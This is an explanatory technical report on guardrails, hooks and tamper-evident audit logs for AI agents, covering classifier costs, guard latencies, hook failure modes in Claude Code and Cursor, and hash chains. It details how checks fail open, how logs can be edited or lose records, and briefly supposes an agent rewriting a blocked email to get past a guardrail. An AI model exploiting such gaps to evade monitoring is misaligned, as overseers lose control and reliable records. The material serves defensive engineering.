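| Separate input and output classifiers | About 0.67 | 18.7 |
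| Exchange classifier | 1 | 8.8 |
| Two stages, no probes | 0.19 | 8.8 |
| Two stages with probes | Under 0.025 | Lowest of the four |

The headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which used more compute than the system it replaced. Relative to that older system, the reduction is about 27-fold. If the older system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as in 2025, the new one would add a little under 1%. This is a rough estimate because the two figures involve different models.

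The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a "shadow deployment", in which Anthropic's classifiers scored exchanges but did not block them. The earlier figure of 0.38 points measured an increase in actual refusals, but this difference in method is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. If errors were independent, about 14% of agent runs with 40 model calls would be wrongly stopped at the earlier rate, and about 2% at the later one. Real errors cluster by topic, so a chemistry teacher's runs would be stopped more often than these averages and a travel agent's less often.

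In more than 1,700 hours of testing, people found no method that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an undefended model gives. This shows that the system is hard to defeat, but it doesn't rule out a successful attack. The two-stage version without probes had passed the same test with its regular testers before outside specialists broke it using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

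These classifiers can block an agent's action, because if one stops the model halfway through writing a tool call, the software has no complete call to carry out. But they look for only one narrow kind of content. A £40 refund to the wrong person contains nothing about weapons, so such a classifier would let it through every time. To stop the refund, an operator needs a check that compares the agent's actions with its assigned task.

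### What the wait comes to

Some newer checks do consider the agent's job, and their developers have measured how long the checks take. Uber built *Persona Guardrail* to keep each of its customer-facing agents within its intended function. Safety Sentry, from Chen and colleagues, reads each tool call before the software runs it. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) takes a more general approach and flags any text that differs too much from examples of safe text.

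| Check | Measured delay | Set-up | Detection quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Guardrail | Median 19 to 25 ms; 90% of calls within 57 to 61 ms | One accelerator, 5 to 50 requests a second, no network or application time | Blocks 95.3% of what it should and 3.6% of what it shouldn't |
| Safety Sentry | 1.57 s per step | One A40 graphics processor; the agent itself takes 3.75 s per step | Refuses 92.7% of the steps it should; asks needlessly on 5% of safe ones |
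| Llama Guard 3 | 0.15 s per step | Same processor and steps as Safety Sentry | No score in the main comparison |
| Trust The Typical | 60 to 155 ms | One H200 graphics processor, batches of up to 64 texts | When it catches 95% of harmful texts, it also flags between 0.4% and 88% of safe ones, depending on the test |

#### Twenty milliseconds at Uber

Uber's guard is fast for a model with 30 billion parameters. It uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token, and it answers with a single token. About 93% of its input is the same instructions and policy every time, so the software stores and reuses the results of processing that part. Uber also runs the model on its own machines. When its engineers tried models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic, network delays kept response times from staying reliably under 100 milliseconds.

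The engineers could have picked a faster model, but it rejected too many legitimate requests. In a separate comparison, the smallest model they tried had a median latency of 81 milliseconds, against 95 for the one they chose. It approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the chosen model approved at least 99%.

How Uber's engineers wrote the policy mattered at least as much as the model. They tested a list of permitted tasks and a list of prohibitions. The list of prohibitions caught 87% of malicious messages but only 14.5% of messages that were merely outside the agent's job, such as a flight booking sent to a banking agent. A refined list of permitted tasks caught 97% and 93.5%, respectively. Using both lists raised overall recall from 95.3% to 98%, but it also raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. These rates come from a benchmark the engineers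 built, mostly from synthetic messages. For live traffic, Uber reports that the guard wrongly blocks under 1% and wrongly allows under 2%.

To keep the delay predictable, the software rejects any prompt above 4,096 tokens before it reaches the guard model, and 2.1% of Uber's production prompts are that long. An operator who copies the design must decide whether to release answers over the limit unchecked or block them. Either choice affects more messages than the guard model's mistakes on legitimate traffic do.

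The guard also receives only the customer's request and the agent's final answer. Many of the harmful agent messages in the benchmark confirm actions the agent has already taken, such as sending money to an unauthorised account, so blocking them comes too late to prevent the harm. Uber's engineers plan to extend the guard to tool calls.

#### A minute over forty steps

Safety Sentry does check tool calls, but it adds a far longer wait. Over a run of 40 steps, the agent alone would take 150 seconds, at 3.75 seconds per step. Safety Sentry would add 1.57 seconds per step, or 62.8 seconds, for a total of nearly 213. Llama Guard 3 would add 6 seconds over the same run.

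Most of the difference in wait comes from how much the two guards write. Safety Sentry averages 78 tokens per check, and the other guard averages three. Safety Sentry writes its private reasoning first, then a single verdict token, then an explanation. Software might avoid some of the wait by running an approved tool as soon as the verdict token appears and sending the explanation straight to the log. The time saved would depend on how many of the 78 tokens are explanation.

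The verdict itself has three values: execute, ask the user, or refuse. The model gives each a probability. If "refuse" is the most likely, the guard refuses. Otherwise it computes

*q*_E = *p*_E / (*p*_E + *p*_A),

where *p*_E and *p*_A are the probabilities of "execute" and "ask", and lets the action run if *q*_E reaches a threshold that the operator sets. Say the model gives 0.60 to executing, 0.30 to asking and 0.10 to refusing, so that *q*_E is 0.67. Chen and colleagues found that the best balance of errors lay at a threshold of 0.38 for a ticketing service and 0.78 for a password store. With these settings, the same action would run on the first and prompt a question on the second. Moving the threshold never turns a refusal into an approval.

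The 1.57 seconds doesn't include the time the user spends answering questions. At a 5% rate of needless questions, a run of 40 safe steps would interrupt the user twice on average. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the interruptions add another minute, about as much as all the checks together.

Safety Sentry is fairly accurate. It chose the right verdict on 91% of test steps, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison favours Safety Sentry, because the researchers had trained it on steps labelled by the same rules as the test, while the other models got only a written prompt. On an email service that was absent from its training, its lead shrank from 18 points to under five. The researchers timed Llama Guard 3 but left it out of their main accuracy comparison, so their results don't show whether it is more accurate than the faster guard, given the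 extra 57 seconds it takes.

#### Fast, but on which texts?

Ganguly and colleagues' method needs no harmful examples. Three small models turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The software then measures how far a new text is from about 40,000 examples of safe use and flags the text if it is too far away.

Checking finished texts took 60 to 155 milliseconds. Llama Guard and another large guard model, MD-Judge, took more than a second in the same test and failed on the larger batches. Chen and colleagues measured 0.15 seconds for Llama Guard 3, but the versions, processors and batch sizes differ, so the results don't conflict. Batching also adds a hidden delay, because the first answer to arrive must wait until there are enough others to fill the batch.

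Accuracy varied widely with the kind of text. With the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful texts, one version of the method wrongly flagged 2% of safe texts on offensive tweets, but 58.5% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 did better on HarmBench, wrongly flagging 36%, when the researchers used its underlying probabilities instead of its "safe" or "unsafe" label.

Ganguly and colleagues suggest using their method as a fast screen in front of a slower model, and the overhead formula shows when that would help. If harmful texts are rare, *q* is roughly the share of safe texts that the screen flags. With the earlier assumptions of 1% for the fast check and 50% for the slow one, checking traffic like the tweets would add 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 2% to generation. Traffic like HarmBench would add 1% + 0.585 × 50%, or about 30%. More than half of those texts would still go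 through the slow check, so a screen that takes a tenth of a second would be of little use. Overall recall could not exceed 95% in either case.

### When one request in ten is slow

In a two-stage system, an exchange that the first stage clears waits only for that quick check, while a flagged one waits for both. A load test by Ndebugre (2026), in *BACGUARD*, shows how this affects a service under heavy traffic. BACGuard sits in front of web applications and stops users from reaching other people's data. It doesn't check agents' output, but it has the same structure, with quick fixed rules for most requests and a language model for the rest.

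Ndebugre sent 300 concurrent requests through it and directed 10% of them to the slow branch, where a language model inspects the application's response. The median time for all requests was 27.7 milliseconds, but the 95th and 99th percentiles were both close to 2 seconds. The median for the slow branch alone was about 2 seconds.

When the 300 requests are lined up from fastest to slowest, the first 270 are those that took the quick path and the last 30 are those that took the slow one. The median falls at about the 150th request, among the quick ones, and the 95th percentile falls at the 285th, among the slow ones. The median would therefore be the same even if the slow path had taken a minute. Whenever more than 5% of requests take the slow path, the 95th percentile shows that path's delay.

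If each of an agent's checks had a 10% chance of going to the slow branch, a run with 40 checks would use that branch four times on average, adding about 8 seconds.

The slow requests also reduced throughput, from 232 requests a second without the guard to 42 with it, a drop of 82%. Multiplying throughput by average time gives the average number of requests in progress. Nine-tenths of requests took around 0.03 seconds and one-tenth took 2, so the average was roughly 0.22 seconds, and 42 × 0.22 is about nine. The test therefore seems to have had only nine or ten requests in progress at any moment, while the others waited. Each two-second request delayed dozens of quick ones that could have used its place. The reported times probably leave out this waiting, in which case a real surge of users would feel slower than the percentiles suggest.

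Removing the slow branch would solve the speed problem but lose part of the protection. In one of the test applications, the fixed rules stopped four of five kinds of unauthorised access. The fifth was visible only in the application's response, and the language model caught it. BACGuard sends such responses to the language model because of their type, whether or not the fixed rules found anything suspicious. The model can therefore catch unauthorised access that the rules miss, which avoids the limit on recall.

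Ndebugre advises services that can't tolerate long delays to limit the requests they send to the language model, or to handle them asynchronously. A service could, for instance, send the model only responses that might contain personal data, and would still check those before the user saw them. Handling the requests asynchronously would restore the speed, but the check would then run in the background and could report other people's data in a response only after the wrong person had received it.

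## Hooks in agent frameworks: what goes wrong when the audit step does not block

At every tool call, operators face the same choice between holding the action until it is checked and checking it later, and they usually make that choice when they set up a hook. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, both let users attach hooks, programs of their own that run at set points in the agent's loop. The same program can block an action or only record it, and sometimes a single setting determines which.

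### How a hook stops a command

Claude Code can run a hook when a session starts or ends, when the user sends a message, before and after each tool call, and when the agent finishes its answer. In an example from Anthropic, a hook guards against commands that delete whole directories:

1. The model generates a call to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The command is `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and everything in it.
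2. Before running the command, Claude Code looks for hooks whose filters match this tool and this command.
3. It starts the hook's script and passes it the tool's name, the arguments and an ID for the call, in JSON, a text format for structured data.
4. The script finds `rm -rf` in the command and prints the decision "deny" with a reason.
5. Claude Code blocks the call and passes the reason to the model.

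The script can also reply "allow", "ask" (which puts the question to the user), or "defer" (which pauses the run so that another program can collect an answer). If several hooks disagree, "deny" takes precedence. If a script prints nothing and ends normally, the call goes on to Claude Code's usual permission checks.

Cursor's hooks work in much the same way. However, Cursor's *Hooks* notes that the general hook for tool calls accepts the reply "ask" but does not currently enforce it, so developers can't rely on that reply to get the user's confirmation.

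A hook that runs after the tool also receives the result. In Claude Code, the hook can replace what the model sees, for example to remove a password, but any file the tool deleted is already gone.

Adding `"async": true` to a Claude Code hook makes its script run in the background while Claude Code carries on without waiting. The script receives the same input and can still print "deny", but the reply has no effect. Any message for the model arrives on the next turn of the conversation, so if the session is idle, the message waits until the user types something. The `asyncRewake` setting lets the script wake the model immediately, which shortens the detection delay but still doesn't stop the tool call.

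Developers can also create a background check by accident. If a hook's script starts a second process to make the decision and then exits, Claude Code soon stops reading the hook's output, so a "deny" that the second process prints after that doesn't block anything.

### Blocking hooks that let actions through

A blocking hook protects the user only if it runs and returns a reply the software can read. By default, most hook failures in either product let the action go ahead.

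One common mistake involves the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. In both products, 0 means success and 2 blocks the action, while other codes normally count as a failure of the hook, and the action proceeds. Unix programs conventionally return 1 when something goes wrong. A script that follows this convention when it finds a forbidden command, and gives no other reply, therefore lets the command run. A hook can also fail by running too long. Most Claude Code hooks that run a script time out after ten minutes by default. Claude Code then cancels the hook, and the call continues to the usual permission checks.

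In a bug report on Cursor's forum, *beforeShellExecution hook*, a user describes a hook that replied "deny", but special characters made the reply invalid JSON, and Cursor ran the command without warning. This can easily happen when a script copies the command into its explanation, because a quotation mark in the command can end the JSON string early and make the whole reply unreadable. The text of a dangerous command can thus disable the hook that should stop it. Blocking with exit code 2 avoids the problem because it doesn't require JSON.

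Cursor (`failClosed`) and Claude Code (`onFailure: "block"`) both have a setting that makes a failed hook block the action. When it is on, a broken script stops the agent's work until somebody repairs it. Claude Code's setting has no effect on hooks that run in the background, so a hook that records actions without delaying the agent can't also stop it when recording fails.

Failing closed doesn't help if the software never starts the hook. Another Cursor user reports in *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* that an August 2026 version of Cursor's command-line agent ignored the user's hooks on Windows. The hooks were set to fail closed, yet the agent read files in a directory they were supposed to protect. The same script returned "deny" when the user ran it by hand, so testing the script alone would not have revealed the fault. Operators can catch this by having the agent try a forbidden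 but harmless action after every update and confirming that the hook blocks it.

Hooks also miss some file reads by design, so a log built from them is incomplete. When a Claude Code user mentions a file with the @ sign, the software normally inserts the file's contents without a tool call, so a hook on file reads doesn't run. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes begin in a read-only environment, where no hooks run.

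### Elastic's recorder

Elastic, a search and security software company, gave hundreds of developers an agent that could run commands on their laptops, and then realised it had no record of what the agent did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes the script of about 280 lines that the company built to record activity in Cursor. Cursor pauses before a shell command, a file read, the start of a sub-agent, or a call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. The script first replies "allow" and then adds a line to a log file, which other software sends to a central database.

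Elastic's script could have refused commands, but the company wanted to see what agents were doing without disrupting anyone's work. It expected developers to uninstall an agent that slowed them down. Replying before logging also keeps a full disk or an error in the logging code from holding up the agent, but it means an action can go ahead without leaving a record.

The recorder logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines in its first two months, or about 200 events per machine per day. At that rate, waiting for checks would probably have added little delay. If every event had waited 1.57 seconds for a guard as slow as Safety Sentry, each machine would have lost about five minutes a day. Fixed rules that take 0.24 milliseconds per event would have added about a twentieth of a second a day. False alarms are a better reason not to block. At Safety Sentry's false alarm rate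 of 5%, an average developer could have faced ten needless questions a day.

Elastic learned from the log that agents read files about four times as often as they ran commands. They also connected to more than 300 different MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. The data also provides a baseline for spotting trouble. If a machine's agent normally reads files containing passwords or keys about four times a day, twenty such reads in an hour outside the current project deserve a look, but the agent will have read all twenty files by the time anyone checks.

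The recorder leaves out prompts and model responses to protect developers' privacy, so it shows which command ran but not why. Developers with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and on a Mac they can edit the log before it leaves the machine. Elastic therefore treats a machine that stays active but stops sending events as a warning sign. Hash chains, which the next section explains, can reveal edits to the log.

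That comparison also catches ordinary mistakes. Elastic's deployment software showed success on every machine, but no events arrived because Cursor needed a restart to load the hooks. Cursor's documentation says Cursor reloads hook files automatically, so either the behaviour has changed or it differs between installations. Elastic also found that Cursor silently failed to run the script if its path contained a space.

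### Cancelling a run that has already acted

When one of the parallel checks in OpenAI's agent toolkit fails, the software stops the run, but it can't undo what a tool has already done. Suppose the check takes 1.5 seconds, the model generates a tool call in 0.8, and the tool cancels a customer's order in another 0.2. The order is cancelled half a second before the check fails.

OpenAI recommends parallel checks when a short wait matters more than avoiding "speculative work". This suits generated text, which the software can discard, but not an action such as cancelling an order. In OpenAI's own example of human approval, the run pauses until a person approves the call to the tool that cancels orders. Developers can also give the tool its own check, which runs before each call and can reject it.

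### A log entry written before the verdict

A guardrail can work correctly and still leave a faulty record. LiteLLM's gateway runs "post-call" guardrails on models' responses and logs each call. In spring 2026, the project merged a fix for the order in which it did the two. CodSpeed's *fix(proxy): defer logging until post-call guardrails complete*, a speed report on the change, lists the edits that went into it. Their titles point to this sequence before the fix:

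1. The model's response reaches the gateway.
2. The gateway starts to write the log entry in the background.
3. The guardrail checks the response.
4. The guardrail finishes, possibly after the gateway has completed the log entry.

After the fix, the gateway waits for the guardrail before it writes the entry.

Under the old order, the log entry could lack the guardrail's result. CodSpeed's *fix(proxy): post-call guardrail response not captured for logging* covers a related fix by the same developer for the same omission. An auditor who found a response with no verdict could not tell whether the guardrail had passed it, blocked it or never checked it. Such faults are hard to notice in testing, because a quick guardrail may finish before the entry is written and a slow one after.

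If logging waits for the guardrail, the log can lack exactly those responses that the guardrail blocked, because a guardrail often blocks a response by raising an error, which can skip the logging code that follows. The developer had to handle several complications of this sort. CodSpeed's *fix(proxy): defer async logging until post-call guardrails complete* shows an earlier version, which the project closed without merging. Its edits include one to stop a logging error from hiding another error and two to stop the guardrail from running twice. The merged version adds code to clean up log entries that are still waiting when a streamed response fails.

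The earlier version also includes an edit that documents post-call guardrails on streamed responses as "audit-only". These guardrails need the complete response. Unless the gateway holds back the stream, as it does by default for Bedrock's guardrail, the user has already received the whole response by the time the guardrail can check it, so the gateway can only log the verdict.

The order also matters for privacy. A company may want to keep customers' names out of its logs but leave them in the answers. WiLine points out in a LiteLLM tutorial that the post-call hook runs before the response reaches the user, so masking names there would also remove them from the answer. LiteLLM's later logging hook can mask names in the logged copy alone.

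A more detailed log entry can expose more than the operator intended. LiteLLM has reported a bug that copied request headers, which can contain passwords and access keys, into guardrail result records. The headers could then end up in the logs that administrators read and in other teams' monitoring systems. Operators can reduce this risk by choosing which fields to log instead of copying the whole request.

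### How a background log loses records

When the log is written in the background, the agent doesn't have to wait for a disk or a server. The software queues each entry in memory, and a separate writer saves the queued entries at intervals, a step called flushing. This can fail in several ways.

The simplest failure is a crash between flushes. If a group of agents produces 40 events a second and the writer flushes every 5 seconds, a crash destroys up to 200 entries, or 100 on average. These are the last entries before the crash, so an investigator needs them most if an agent's action caused it. Flushing every half second would reduce the maximum loss to 20 entries but require ten times as many writes.

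A slow log server can cause more entries to be lost than a crash. Suppose the agents produce 40 entries a second, the writer can save only 30, and the queue holds 1,000. The queue fills in 100 seconds, and the software then has to discard one entry in four. If the slowdown lasts ten minutes, 5,000 entries are lost. A larger queue postpones the loss, but a crash then destroys more entries. The software could instead make the agents wait for space in the queue, which would slow them to 30 events a second. At the very least, it should count the entries it drops so that an auditor can see the gap.

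Entries can also arrive in the wrong order. When the model requests several tools at once, Claude Code runs their hooks at the same time, and each background hook has its own process. If an agent copies a database and then deletes the original, a short delay in the first hook can put the deletion first in the log, so that the agent appears to have copied a database that no longer existed. Timestamps may not show the correct order, because the one in Elastic's sample entry is precise only to the second, and an agent can complete several calls in that time. Numbering the events before passing them to a background process avoids this problem. Claude Code also has a hook that runs once after all the tools in a group have finished and receives the whole group, though not necessarily in the order the tools finished.

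Finally, a run may end or be interrupted before the log is complete. Developers often run Claude Code from a script, without an interactive session, and when such a run finishes, Claude Code kills any background hooks that are still running. Hooks that run at the end of a session get only 1.5 seconds by default, so one that needs 2 seconds to send its records to a server won't finish. If the user presses Esc during a tool call, Claude Code cancels the hooks that would have recorded the result. A user is most likely to press Esc when the agent is doing something wrong, so the missing record may be an important one.

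| Fault | Remedy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Crash before a flush | Flush more often, or save the entry before the action | More writes, or a short wait at each action |
| Full queue | Make the agent wait, or count what the software drops | A slower agent, or a known gap |
| Wrong order | Number events before they enter the queue | A shared counter for each run |
| Program ends too early | Allow more time at shutdown, or send records from a separate process | A slower exit, or another process to watch |
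| Log unavailable | Fail closed | The agent stops whenever the log does |

### An audit that outlives its request

A background audit may also depend on software that the operator has since replaced. *AiFlow* (Zhang, 2026) studies a service that runs a language model with filters and can replace a filter without shutting down. The service must keep the old filter until nothing is using it. If it counts only the users still waiting for an answer, the count can reach zero while a background audit is still using the old filter.

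Zhang tested two safeguards. One checks, when an operator prepares a new version, that its filter is the approved one. The other keeps the old version until all the registered work from each request has finished, including any audit. Zhang then introduced faults by swapping in an unguarded filter, by holding an audit open during an update, and by doing both at once, and ran each test three times. Either safeguard alone contained the fault in six of the nine runs, and the two together contained it in all nine. This is expected if each safeguard missed only the fault it was not designed for, because when both faults occurred together, stopping either one was enough to stop the update.

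The operator can apply the second safeguard in two ways, and each has a drawback. The service can refuse new requests until the old work has finished, but then a slow audit delays unrelated users. Or it can start the new version at once, but then it has to keep both versions in memory. With updates every 400 milliseconds, the service answered more requests within half a second using the second approach, at both loads that Zhang tried. Nine tests with deliberate faults show that an operator can't treat a request as finished just because the user has an answer, but they don't show how often this problem occurs in practice.

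### Recording the intention before the action

The best protection against lost records is to write two for each action, one before it and one after. In the refund example, the software would first save an entry such as "about to refund £40, call 7" and wait for confirmation that it is on disk. It would then call the payment system and record that call 7 had succeeded. If the machine crashed between the two entries, the log would contain only the first, and the shop would know to check the payment system to see whether the money had moved. The shop would have no reason to check if the software wrote a record only after the refund, because the crash would leave no entry at all.

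Only the first record, which states the intention, has to block. The second can go through a background queue, because if it is lost, the intention will have no matching record and the gap will be visible. If saving the intention takes 5 milliseconds per step, it adds only 0.2 seconds to the 40-step, 150-second run in the Safety Sentry example.

Measurements on a database also suggest that careful logging can add little overhead. *Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (Stavrakakis, Misono and colleagues, 2026) presents GDPRuler, which enforces privacy rules on a database and keeps a protected log of the operations those rules cover. The whole system ran at about 61% of the database's normal throughput, but logging reduced throughput by only 2%. Most of the slowdown came from other sources, such as running on an isolated machine and enforcing the rules. Logging added little overhead partly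 because the log was compact and left out irrelevant operations. Agents work far more slowly than databases, so logging should slow them by an even smaller percentage.

An audit log needs the same ID in both records to match an intended call with its outcome. Cursor passes the same ID to the hooks that run before and after each tool call. When a user refuses permission for a call, Cursor runs its hook for failed calls and gives the refusal as the reason. Claude Code runs the hook before the call but not the one for failures, so a missing outcome in the log can mean either that the user refused the command or that a crash interrupted it. Elastic's recorder logs shell commands before and after they run, but file edits only afterwards, so a crash in the middle of an edit may leave no entry.

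Like any other log entry, an intention record doesn't stop a harmful action. For that, the agent has to wait for a check.

### When to make the agent wait

An operator can decide whether to wait by comparing the expected loss with the cost of the check. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *r* the check's recall, and *D* the part of the loss that late detection can't undo. Blocking is worthwhile if

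*p* · *r* · *D* > *c*,

where *c* is the average cost per action of the delay and of false stops.

The following figures are invented. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful and the check catches 80% of those. If a harmful action permanently destroys $50,000 worth of data, blocking saves an average of 0.00001 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $0.40 per action. If the loss is $5, blocking saves $0.00004 per action, which wouldn't justify any noticeable wait.

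Suppose a developer's time costs $90 an hour, or 2.5 cents a second. A 2-second check costs 5 cents if the developer has to wait for it. If the check wrongly stops 1% of actions, and each false stop wastes two minutes, that adds 1% × $3 = 3 cents. The total is 8 cents, so blocking pays for itself when *D* is above $0.08 / (0.00001 × 0.8) = $10,000. The threshold would be much lower for an overnight run with nobody waiting.

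Blocking on a fixed rule can be worthwhile at much smaller stakes. For example, a rule might run in under a millisecond, wrongly stop one action in 10,000, and catch only 40% of harmful actions. It would cost about $0.0003 per action, nearly all from false stops, and would pay for itself when *D* is above about $75.

The operator can also make only the riskiest actions wait for the check. Suppose a filter picks out 1% of actions, such as deletions and payments, including the one in 100,000 that is harmful. Then *p* is 1 in 1,000 for those actions, and the 2-second check is worth its cost when *D* is above $100. The other 99% of actions run without delay. As with Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, the check never runs on a harmful action that the filter misses. Anthropic describes part of Claude Code's filtering for hooks as "best-effort" and recommends its permission system for rules that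 must always hold.

*GENESIS* (Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way. Its agents write and test software for mobile networks, and hooks run around every action. Some hooks only record events or keep a history of changes. Others are safety checks that the agents can't bypass, and these apply to actions that affect critical equipment such as radios.

The hardest number to estimate is *p*. If an operator observes *n* actions and none does harm, the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*, assuming the actions are independent. Showing that *p* is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 harmless actions. Elastic's machines produce that many events in a day and a half, but somebody would have to establish that none did harm. A new model or a malicious web page can also change *p* suddenly. When *D* is very large, blocking is safer than relying on a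 low estimate of *p*.

*D* is easier to change. It covers only what the operator can't recover, so if an agent deletes a folder of build files, *D* is only the few minutes it takes to rebuild them. For a database with hourly backups, *D* is at most about an hour of data plus the interruption, provided the agent can't delete the backups as well. An operator can also have the delete tool move data to a holding area for 24 hours before erasing it, which gives a background check a day to find a mistake while the agent keeps working. Money that has left the account and a password that has reached a stranger can't go into a holding area, so actions that send money or could reveal a password still need a check that finishes first.

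## Tamper-evident logs of agent runs: how they work and how little they slow the agent

A shop that logs every refund before and after the payment may still be unable to settle a dispute, because the log doesn't show who approved the refund or because an administrator later changed the amount. The shop can avoid gaps by deciding in advance which fields to record. It can also use a tamper-evident log, in which changing an entry leaves a mismatch that anyone can check. In the few measurements available, recording the chosen fields in a tamper-evident log adds less than 1% to an agent's running time.

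### What to record

For the £40 refund, a useful record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 8812, step 4 | Which other records belong with this one? |
| Time | 14:03:07.412 | Did the approval come before the payment? |
| Requester | Customer 5190 | For whom did the agent act? |
| Model | The exact version that answered | Can an investigator repeat the test? |
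| Inputs and sources | Customer's message; order database | Did the agent rely on an unsupported claim? |
| Tool call | Refund £40 on order 7731 | What did the model request? |
| Authorization | Refunds up to £100 need no approval | Who or what allowed it? |
| Guardrail verdict | Allow, under version 12 of the rules | Did a check run, and with what result? |
| Result | Payment receipt | Did the money move? |

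In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder with similar fields. It stores the call that the model proposed separately from the command that ran, because the two can differ. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, which varies between model versions and can contain private information. Some providers may also forbid customers to log it.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one of the researchers' simulated incidents, a text search for guardrail checks in a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A query on the guardrail field returned only that entry.

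A model's name may not be enough to identify it. Xi (2026), in *Persona—Execution Separation*, reports that on 10 September 2026 a provider retired the weights behind the name "deepseek-v4-flash" and began sending requests for that name to a successor, with no signal to callers. Anyone who tried to reproduce a faulty August refund after the switch would have tested a different model, so Xi wants each record to include the identifier of the model that served the request.

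One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If refunds above £100 need a manager's approval but the software never records approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether a £150 refund broke the rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows three outcomes when a program checks a log against a rule: complied, violated, or undecidable.

### A shared format

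If every product names its fields differently, an auditor needs new software for each one. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data, addresses this with conventions for generative AI. They describe a run as a set of spans, each recording one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start and end times. Spans from the same run share an identifier, and each can point to the operation that started it, so software can reconstruct the run as a tree.

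Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, compared these spans with the records they think an audit needs. The spans include times, each component's role and tool-call identifiers. They omit labels for how trustworthy and sensitive each input is, and they don't count how often an agent has used an approval. That count matters because an agent that crashes and retries could use one approval for two refunds. Operators can add the missing fields without replacing their monitoring software, which can carry the fuller records as spans.

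A shared format doesn't protect the records, though. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that OpenTelemetry and similar tools assume that the operator is cooperative and can edit the log.

### A hash chain with three records

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same data always produces the same code, and with a good function even a tiny change produces a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates the hash of each record from the record's content and the previous hash:

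*h*ₙ = *H*(content of record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁).

A toy function shows how this works. It adds 31 times the previous hash to 17 times the refund in pounds, then keeps the last three digits of the sum. The chain starts from 0.

| Record | Refund | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40 | 31 × 0 + 17 × 40 = 680 | 680 |
| 2 | £900 | 31 × 680 + 17 × 900 = 36,380 | 380 |
| 3 | £25 | 31 × 380 + 17 × 25 = 12,205 | 205 |

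Later, an administrator changes the £900 in record 2 to £90. A verifier recalculates 31 × 680 + 17 × 90 = 22,610, which gives a hash of 610. The stored hash is 380, so verification fails.

The administrator could replace the 380 with 610. Record 3 would then give 31 × 610 + 17 × 25 = 19,335, whose last three digits, 335, don't match the stored 205. To hide the change, he would have to recalculate every hash from record 2 to the end.

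At 48 microseconds per record, the typical time in Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, an administrator's program could rebuild 10,000 records in about half a second. The new log would be internally consistent, so the shop could detect the tampering only if someone outside the administrator's control had kept the old final hash, 205.

The toy function also makes it easy to change a record without changing its hash. For example, a refund of £1,900 in record 2 gives the same hash as £900. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

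Signing the records adds protection, because the administrator would need the private key to sign his new version. This helps only if he can't get the key, so the key shouldn't be on a machine that he or the agent controls. Nian and colleagues note that signing an old log can't show that nobody changed it before the signing.

### What a valid chain can hide

If someone deletes the last 50 records, the remaining records still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain in which each record stores only the hash of the one before it. They edited or deleted records at ten places in a log of 10,000, and checking the chain revealed the change at nine of them. The exception was the last record, which had no later record to reveal the mismatch. When they instead recorded a second, internally consistent version of events, checking the chain alone never revealed it.

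The remedy is to keep the latest hash somewhere else. The researchers use a Merkle tree, which hashes each record in a batch of 100, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one is left. The software links that hash to the previous batch and publishes it on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. The researchers detected every false version by comparing it with the published hashes.

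The structure also lets the shop prove that one record belongs to a batch without revealing the other 99. The shop discloses the record and seven hashes, and the verifier uses them to recalculate the published hash. The full text of messages and results can stay in a separate encrypted store, with only its hash in the chain. Anyone can work out a short value, such as an order number, from its hash by hashing every possibility, so Shah and Kathrotia suggest using hashes that require a secret key for such identifiers.

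The more often the software publishes a hash, the less recent history an attacker can rewrite. At one event per second, publishing after every 100 events leaves at most 100 seconds exposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Publishing every 10 events would reduce the exposure to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

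Most operators don't need a blockchain. The shop could instead send its latest hash to its accountant every minute. The researchers consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and recommend a public ledger for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral record keeper. They did not test the public ledger against the cheaper alternatives.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that the software never recorded. If an agent reaches the payment system by a route the recorder doesn't cover, or a hook silently fails to run, the chain remains valid.

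A chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If faulty or compromised software pays £900 but records £40, the log will still pass verification. The same is true of a falsified transcript, a problem that comes up again in the Hugging Face incident. To catch this, the shop has to compare the log with a record from another source, such as the payment company's statement.

### What makes a run auditable

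Nian and colleagues define auditability as the property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to determine whether it followed its rules and who was responsible. They set five conditions:

1. The auditor can recover each relevant action.
2. The record covers the context, including retries, approvals and handovers.
3. A program can check the record against the rules.
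4. The auditor can trace responsibility from the tool back to the person who made the request.
5. The record has protection against undetected changes.

The second condition matters when, for example, a guardrail blocks an agent's email and the agent rewrites it and sends it. If the log contains only the sent email, the auditor can't tell whether it was a normal message or a successful attempt to get around the rule.

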